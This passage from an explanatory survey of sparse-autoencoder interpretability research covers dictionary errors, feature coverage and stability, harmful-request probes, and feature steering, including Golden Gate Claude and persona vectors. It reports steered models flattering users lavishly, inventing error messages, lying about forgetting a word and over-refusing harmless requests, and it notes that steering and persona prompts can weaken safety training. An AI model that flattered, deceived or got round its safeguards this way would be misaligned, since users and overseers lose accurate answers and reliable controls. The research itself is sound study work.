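Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors dictionaries make when reconstructing activations. They collected about 247,000 activations, using existing dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted each reconstruction from its activation to get the error, a list of numbers. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 activations to predict the error from the activation, then tested it on the rest. The formula predicted about half of the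 error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The size of the error alone was easier to predict.

Engels and colleagues think it more likely that the SAEs mostly fail to learn whole groups of directions than that they shrink everything. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if shrinkage were the explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, would then be close to 1, but it was around 0.5. Larger dictionaries also tended to struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones.

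Predictability alone doesn't rule out noise, because a formula that takes the whole activation as input also takes in any noise in it. In a more direct test, they split the error into the part the formula predicted and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. They ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions, added back one part or the other, and measured how much the model's predictions improved. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size. If later layers ignored the missing material, adding it back would have made no difference.

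Nonlinear error may also limit what larger dictionaries can achieve. At the two middle layers where Engels and colleagues had the most dictionaries to compare, this error stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. At other layers it shrank somewhat. The team also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. A more thorough search for the best combination of existing features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues infer that this part probably doesn't consist of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

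### Loss recovered

To see how the errors affect behaviour, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and check how well the model still predicts text. They measure this by the language model's loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

A raw loss is hard to interpret, so many papers convert it into a percentage. At the bottom of the scale is the same model with every activation at that layer set to zero, and at the top is the intact model:

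loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − loss of the intact model)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction gives 2.18. The reconstruction then recovers (12.0 − 2.18) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) = 9.82 ÷ 10, or 98.2%.

Those losses are invented, but 98.2% is also the real result for OpenAI's 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary. Gao and colleagues give it only in a footnote, because they think even a very poor reconstruction of the activations can score highly on this scale. In the main text, they instead report that training a language model to the same loss would take 10% of the compute used for GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

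Both figures measure the same damage against different baselines. Zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the earlier layers have computed. A model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 possible tokens would have a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, so the zeroed model in the example, with a loss of 12.0, does worse than uniform guessing. A reconstruction that preserves only the basics, such as which words are common and which can follow "the", already lowers the loss most of the way from 12.0 to 2.0.

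A model needs most of its training compute to gain the last few hundredths of loss recovered. Suppose the loss in the example falls by 0.18 for every tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10% of the compute then has a loss of 2.18, the same as the full model running on reconstructions, and one trained with 1% has a loss of 2.36. If the 1% model replaces the zeroed one at the bottom of the scale, the loss recovered drops from 98.2% to 50%.

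The compute measure gives a better sense of proportion, but it requires knowing how the model's loss depends on compute, which outsiders rarely know for a commercial product. It is also an average over ordinary text, so a reconstruction that slightly damages every prediction can score the same as one that ruins a few skills. OpenAI replaced activations at just one layer of GPT-4, whereas attribution graphs need substitutes at every layer, and errors can build up from one layer to the next.

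A dictionary's reconstruction error only partly indicates how much it damages the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a dictionary and kept the number of active features fixed, error and damage fell together along a smooth curve. But when they compared designs on GPT-2, TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than other designs with the same reconstruction error.

### Looking up known concepts

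These percentages don't show which concepts are missing, so Templeton and colleagues chose families of related concepts and searched the Sonnet dictionaries for each member. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely have passed, but one for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not have.

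Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Their method could have missed a few, for instance if a borough's feature ranked below the top five or had a poor explanation. They conclude that Sonnet has many more features than they extracted and that larger dictionaries might find them.

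Whether a concept has its own feature depends closely on how often it comes up in text. The team tested this on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live features. That frequency was roughly one mention per million tokens in the smallest dictionary, which had about 1 million live features, and roughly one per 12 million in the largest, which had about 12 million.

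Capturing rare concepts therefore requires a very large dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. If 65% of the features died again, the total would be close to 3 billion. The training text would also have to grow in proportion if an SAE must be trained on a certain number of examples of a concept to learn it. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned about an obscure toxin may therefore find no feature for it, even if the model can discuss the toxin at length.

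The frequencies are rough, because the team counted names in a stand-in for the SAEs' training text. For names with another common meaning, such as "lead", the counts overstated how often the concept appeared. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the test can't separate concepts that were too rare in the SAEs' training text from concepts that were too rare in Sonnet's.

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The dictionary might rebuild Sonnet's activation for a borough quite accurately from features of this kind, even though a search of its labels for that borough would find nothing. The 60% for boroughs and the 65% for variance therefore measure different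 things.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Counting missing features only makes sense if there is a definite set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training multiple SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their initial weights.

Features come out in no particular order, so an algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In Pythia 160M, a small open research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared only 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained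 nine dictionaries on Pythia in all, and about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are interpretable, so a single run can miss interpretable features that another run finds. For example, one unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words.

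Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which makes it less likely that scale will produce a complete list of features. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. This suggests that the Sonnet dictionaries, which used an L1 penalty, may be more reproducible than the GPT-4 one, which used TopK, though Paulo and Belrose tested neither. Google DeepMind's team told them that every SAE in the first *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so comparisons between layers in that collection may show more agreement than independent training would produce.

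Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature, the share of the other runs that contained a similar direction. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models differed, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

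Unstable features mattered less. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, the team deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

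Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features often describe the same region of activation space in different ways. If some activations vary freely within a plane, one run might describe positions in it by how far north and east they are, and another by how far northeast and northwest. The two runs would share no directions, even though they describe the same plane. The team tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a plane. Those 20 came back about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 came back in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable features also spanned much the same region from run to run. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

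Their comparison of SAE designs shows how reconstruction and stability can pull in opposite directions:

| SAE design, all on the same GPT-2 layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

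The old L1 design is the most reproducible but the least accurate. More training doesn't eliminate the instability. With TopK and 64 active features, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

In a control experiment in the same paper, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model could still write high-scoring labels for the features, but hardly any of the features were stable. A plausible automatic label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

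Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar disagreement between measures when they varied the amount of training data. The reference was a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 1% as many, came fairly close to the reference in preserving the model's predictions, and one trained on 50 million did almost as well as the reference. But only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Someone who judged by reconstruction alone could stop training early and end up with mostly different features. Two full-length runs would presumably also differ somewhat, given what Paulo and Belrose found.

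The choice of data also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random sample of activations with one chosen to be as varied as possible. The random sample gave better reconstructions, but the varied one gave features that were easier to label in 79% of comparisons.

### Whether features are basic units

Even a feature that appears in every run may be divisible into more basic ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests of whether SAEs can produce a unique and complete list of indivisible features.

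One test moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of them improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so they carry information that it lacked. Others can only replace features it already has, because they carry similar information. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and nothing suggests that the larger one is complete.

The other test trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as if it were an activation. Features often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so many of them were not indivisible. A hypothetical feature for Alcatraz, for example, might combine features for prisons, islands and San Francisco.

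If a model has no unique list of features, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of them a dictionary contains. The boroughs test doesn't have this problem because its list comes from the world rather than from the model. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find basic units or choose the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend viewing a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations.

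### Detecting harmful requests

An incomplete dictionary might still be good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected SAEs to do well on prompts unlike the training examples. A linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

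The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The team also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words they contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and ways of making alarming prompts harmless that were not in the training set.

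A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. An SAE probe using about 20 features fit the training set and worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions gave the most informative result about coverage. Like the successful probe, it could combine all the numbers, but it did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. So the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, as well as spreading harmful intent over many features. Smith and colleagues are unsure why no suitable feature turned up. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe is combining many concepts, or it may have one that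 the SAE failed to learn.

### A broader test of probes

A single task could be a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one statement follows from another. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared these probes with ones trained on the raw activations using five standard methods, ranging from a linear classifier to a small neural network.

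Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This avoided making SAEs look better than they are by trying many SAE probes and reporting the best. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

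The team had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, where a head start from ready-made concepts should be worth more. They tried four:

| Condition | What the team changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average improvement |
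| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | No average improvement |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as another language | Often worse than a linear probe |

Gao and colleagues had earlier found that single features of the GPT-4 dictionary predicted labels better than single coordinates of the residual stream, which are a much easier standard to beat than a trained linear probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task paper, reports that the team's own early SAE results looked promising until it found strong alternatives to compare them with. The post adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

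### DeepMind's change of priorities and the case for discovery

Google DeepMind's team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. Smith and colleagues say that their own result would not have been enough to change course, and that it mattered more in combination with other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find cases where they beat simple methods. The team planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

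They wrote that they would keep SAEs as one of their tools, and that further work should focus on understanding SAEs' flaws rather than improving reconstruction scores. Nine months later, the company released *Gemma Scope 2*.

The main argument for keeping dictionaries is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for, while a probe can only find what someone already suspects. On this view, detection is the wrong test. In their own project, Smith and colleagues found from SAE features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they removed these differences before comparing methods. Otherwise, the linear probes might have relied on the formatting and done worse on new prompts, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

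Kantamneni and colleagues also found some value in readable features. One of their probes, which used eight features to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence, did poorly on altered prompts. One of those features was labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When the team kept only the feature with the most relevant label, the probe did slightly better on the altered prompts. The team also used SAEs to look for misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but simpler methods without SAEs achieved similar results. Smith and colleagues accept that they too could probably have found their formatting problem another way, given more time.

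Discovery also depends on how good the labels are, and average scores can overstate their quality. Smith and colleagues point out that most evaluations pick features at random, so a feature that is active on a large share of tokens counts the same as one that rarely activates. If the most frequently active features are the hardest to interpret, most labels in a dictionary can be good while many of the features active on a typical sentence remain poorly explained. The team therefore experimented with weighting each feature's score by how often the feature activates.

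A surprising feature gives researchers a lead they can follow up with other methods, such as steering the model with it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The concept may be too rare to have its own feature, it may be part of the reconstruction error, or a dictionary trained with another random seed might have included it. For example, Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found no feature for about 40% of them.

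## Steering: changing a feature to see what it does

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to. Steering tests whether the feature also affects what the model writes.

### Clamping a feature and adding a vector

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping, which means holding one feature at a chosen value. They ran the model as far as the middle layer and split the activation h into the dictionary's reconstruction ĥ and the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. In the reconstruction, they replaced the strength fⱼ of one feature with a fixed value c. They then added the error back unchanged and let the later layers continue from the new activation:

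h′ = (ĥ with fⱼ set to c) + (h − ĥ)

Everything except the altered feature cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (c − fⱼ)wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's direction. Adding the error back matters because the Sonnet dictionaries miss up to 35% of the variance. If the later layers received only the reconstruction, a change in the output could come from the missing material instead of the clamped feature.

The value c is a multiple of the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training text, so "10×" means ten times that maximum. The encoder never produces a negative strength, but c can be negative, which subtracts the feature's direction. The team clamped the feature at every token, in both the user's message and the answer.

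The small dictionary from the earlier example shows how large such a change can be. At the activation (1.4, 0.2), feature 2, with direction (0, 1), had a strength of zero. The reconstruction was (1.2, 0) and the error was (0.2, 0.2). Suppose feature 2 reached a maximum of 0.5 in training and a researcher clamps it to 10× that maximum, or 5. The reconstruction becomes (1.2, 5), and adding the error gives (1.4, 5.2), which is nearly four times as long as the original activation.

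An older way to steer needs no dictionary. The researcher collects some texts that show a concept and some that don't, and subtracts the average activations:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. As with a linear probe, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance, and v also reflects any other difference between the two sets of texts, such as length or tone. This method adds the same amount at every token, whereas clamping adds less where the feature is already active.

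### What happened in Claude 3 Sonnet

When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature based on texts that mention the bridge, but changing it had this effect even in conversations that didn't mention the bridge. The table lists some of their other experiments.

| Feature | Clamped to | Situation | Normal output | Steered output |
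|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code errors | 3× | A correct Python function adds 1 and 2 | No error | An invented error message claiming that Python can't add two integers |
| Code errors | −5× | The same function with a misspelled variable | An error message | The result the function would give without the bug |
| Addition | 5× | A function multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | A user claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" | A polite correction | Lavish praise for the user's genius |
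| Internal conflict | 2× | A user has told Sonnet to forget a word | A claim to have forgotten it | The word, and an explanation that Sonnet can't forget it |
| Assistant | −2× | A user asks Sonnet who it is | An AI made by Anthropic | "I am a person who is here to help you." |

The addition result is unusually specific. Sonnet gave the wrong answer and also explained that the function returns the sum of its two inputs, although the code multiplied them. This fits the idea that later layers use the feature to determine which operation a function performs. The team had separate evidence for that role, since the feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect when Sonnet ran code that did add.

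Clamping the code-error feature had an effect in both directions, so the invented error message is harder to dismiss as general confusion. When the researchers also added a new Python prompt after the buggy code, the negative clamp made Sonnet rewrite the function without the bug. They caution that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

In the forgetting example, the researchers found the internal-conflict feature by looking at which features were active just before Sonnet's untrue answer, and wrote that they might not otherwise have thought to look for it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also made Sonnet tell the truth. The team tried only one simple prompt, so these results do not show that either feature detects lies in general.

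Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, because some features push it towards content that its training normally prevents.

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's post announcing the demonstration, this version would recommend spending $10 on the bridge toll and would write a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the blogger Simon Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

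A prompt telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge could produce similar answers, but Anthropic stressed that it had not added such a prompt or trained the model further. It called the intervention a precise, surgical change to the model's activations. That description fits the change itself, which affects one direction at one layer, but the effects on the output were much broader. The bridge turned up in answers to most questions, and Anthropic warned users that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

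### What a steering result proves

If raising a praise feature reliably makes a model flatter its users, the feature can cause flattery, but the model may normally flatter people for some other reason. For example, Sonnet's dictionaries also contain a feature for expressing empathy or agreement, which could be responsible in an ordinary conversation. To attribute a particular flattering answer to the praise feature, a researcher would have to find it active there and show that removing it makes the answer less flattering.

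Steering results also call for caution because of the size of the intervention. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features above the maximum recorded in training to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, and they changed only one at a time. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Even at lower values above the maximum, later layers receive an activation they would rarely or never encounter otherwise, so they may not process it as they would a normal instance of the concept.

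Setting a feature to zero is usually a gentler test, because most features are at zero most of the time. The team did this with the Kobe Bryant prompt and with a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Of the features active on the second prompt, the two that did most to make Sonnet prefer "sad" to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This is better evidence about how Sonnet reaches an answer than forcing the sadness feature to 5×, although it covers only two candidate words in one sentence. Across the two prompts, a feature's activity had a correlation of only about 0.12 with how much removing it changed the answer.

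### A larger test on social bias

The examples in the Sonnet paper show selected features on selected prompts. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported a more systematic test of 29 features from the largest Sonnet dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and gave the steered model several multiple-choice tests. MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, measured general ability. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias. The researchers also asked the model for opinions on abortion and immigration.

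Accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA stayed fairly steady at steering values between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was similar for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The paper's bridge demonstration used 10×, but the evaluation did not include that feature.

In an example from the appendix to the evaluation by Durmus and colleagues (2024), the prompt asks Sonnet to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the answers use both "he" and "she". With the feature for awareness of gender bias at a factor of 5, Sonnet uses "she" and adds a remark about the history of nursing. At 12, it talks about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

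Within the safe range, many features had the expected effect. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and moving one for left-wing politics lowered it by 47. But the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature labelled as being about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9. Someone choosing between the two by label to steer the model's answers on immigration would have picked the weaker one.

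Turning the gender-bias feature up from −5 to 5 raised Sonnet's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The feature responds to discussions of bias, and Anthropic suggests that turning it up makes the model overemphasise gender, which the test counts as bias. Because the label is based on the texts that activate the feature, it doesn't show whether turning the feature up will make the answers more or less biased.

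The most encouraging result came from steering a feature for presenting multiple perspectives. Compared with no steering, a steering factor of 5 reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. Steering a feature for neutrality also reduced all nine kinds of bias, but slightly lowered accuracy.

Durmus and colleagues also tried ordinary prompts. When told to take a generally pro-choice view, Sonnet gave 12.8% anti-abortion answers, and when told to take a generally anti-abortion view, it gave 83%. These prompts also affected its answers about immigration, which were 16.3% anti-immigration with the pro-choice prompt and 51.5% with the anti-abortion prompt. Part of the spillover from steering may therefore reflect how Sonnet associates political opinions, so a cleaner dictionary would not necessarily remove it.

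The evaluation covered only 29 of the model's millions of features, and its multiple-choice questions may not predict how the model behaves in conversation. The researchers also applied steering while the model processed the user's question as well as while it answered, so some effects may come from a change in how it interpreted the question. They concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

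Steering also had side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that turning up features related to refusal made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning.

### Comparison with simpler methods

If a simple difference vector steers a model as well as a feature does, steering with a dictionary takes more computation than necessary. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods in seven cases where feature steering had already worked. For each case, they built a difference vector from the few examples they had used to find the feature, often just one or two, and adjusted its strength by hand. The difference vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and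 code errors, they could not get a useful effect from it.

The comparison favoured features because the team picked cases in which features worked. Templeton and colleagues also pointed out that most users could collect more examples, and that other methods might then do as well or better.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts it used came from the published labels of *Gemma Scope* features. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 examples that contained it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers served as examples without it. The supervised methods were trained on these examples. The test then gave Gemma everyday instructions and measured whether each method could make the answer include the concept.

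A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that talks only about a bridge gets no credit. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and used the best strength on the other half.

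The table shows averages over two layers of each model. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each method detects the concept in a text. It is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering score, 0 to 2 | Wins against the SAE feature | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
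| LoReFT, a form of finetuning | 0.741 | 89.0% | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | – | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

Prompting was far ahead, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scores hardly changed. Simple difference vectors scored slightly better than SAE features, but still poorly. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came closest to the standard methods. Like a difference vector, it uses a single direction, but that direction is trained directly to make the model produce the example answers.

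*AxBench* doesn't contradict the Sonnet result, because the two used very different numbers of examples. The difference between two texts includes accidental differences as well as the intended one. Averaging over 72 texts of each kind reduces the accidental part by a factor of about 8.5 (the square root of 72), provided the accidents are independent. At less than $0.00006 each, the 144 examples cost under a cent in total.

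Other differences between the studies make it hard to say how SAE steering on Sonnet would have scored:

| | Sonnet comparison | *AxBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 7, chosen because feature steering worked | 500, sampled from automatic labels |
| Examples for the difference vector | Often one or two | 72 with the concept, 72 without |
| How researchers changed the SAE feature | Clamping | Adding a multiple of its direction |
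| Dictionary size | Up to 34 million features | About 16,000 |
| Assessment | The researchers' own reading | A language model's grades |

The labels are a particular weakness of *AxBench*, because each method must produce the concept named in a feature's label. If the label is wrong, the feature will probably fail, but the other methods can still succeed because their training examples illustrate the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe individual words and miss abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result. On the other hand, the test favored the SAE by taking every concept from its dictionary, so each one had a matching feature. A test on London boroughs or rare toxins would have included concepts with no matching feature.

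### Choosing a feature that affects the output

Better labels alone may not be enough to improve steering, because a direction that identifies a concept in the input can be the wrong one for producing it in the output. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection, yet among the worst for steering.

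*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) builds on this difference by giving each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that the feature's direction would promote if the model converted it straight into a prediction. The input score is high when these tokens are also the ones that activate the feature most. The output score is high when turning up the feature makes the model more likely to produce them. One Gemma 2 feature that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but steers badly. At a high strength, the model repeats "school" over and over, as if completing "primary school".

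Features with high output scores steered better and more coherently. According to the paper, removing the others improved SAE steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods. The same improvement would raise *AxBench*'s average of 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.5, which would beat the difference vectors and approach ReFT-r1 but still fall well short of prompting. The method also can't help with a concept if the dictionary has only input features for it.

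Steering with just one feature may also waste information, because dictionaries often split a concept into several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several steering methods and tasks, this practice did not select the most effective features. Features with directions similar to a linear probe's often worked about as well as the top-ranked ones, so the paper proposes adding such features to the selection.

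These improvements answer part of the criticism in *AxBench*, but they also weaken one argument for dictionaries. A researcher who needs labelled examples of a behaviour to choose features could use the same examples to compute a difference vector or train ReFT-r1.

### Persona vectors and the assistant direction

Much of the work on steering a model's character uses difference vectors. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the extraction of these vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Their system takes a description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The researchers then take the model's average activation during answers that show the trait and subtract its average during answers that don't. They tested the resulting vectors on two open-weight chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

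Adding a trait's vector made the model show the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. When the team finetuned the models on various datasets, the shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated with how much of the trait the models showed afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Because training produced these shifts without steering, this evidence avoids some of the doubts about extreme clamping.

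Subtracting a vector after finetuning reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered MMLU scores, especially at high steering strengths. The team therefore tried adding the vector during finetuning and removing it afterwards. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, finetuning should change the weights less to produce it. This limited the unwanted change and preserved more of the model's general ability.

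In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the assistant character as a whole. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles. For each model, they computed the direction by taking the average activation when the model answered as its usual self and subtracting the average across the roles. Pushing activations away from the assistant end of this direction made the models more willing to take on other identities, much as Sonnet called itself a person when its assistant feature was set to −2×. Stronger pushes often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

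The models also moved along this direction without any steering. They stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding, but tended to drift away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum value τ for the activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v)v

Here v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1. The formula raises the component to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers chose τ from the range of values the models normally produce, so the correction was much milder than clamping a feature to ten times its maximum. On prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training, the correction cut harmful responses by roughly half, with little or no loss on tests of general ability.

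## How an attribution graph is built and how faithful it is

Steering can show that a feature affects what a model writes, but not what activated the feature or which other features passed its effect on to the output. A list of active features doesn't show these things either. For example, a feature for plural nouns and one that makes plural verbs more likely might both be active on "The keys on the table". The list would be the same whether the first feature activated the second or something else in the sentence did.

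An attribution graph adds the connections and gives each one a number. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in the small model GPT-2. Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach in March 2025. They developed their method on an 18-layer research model called 18L, where they made most of their measurements, and also trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

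### Training a cross-layer transcoder

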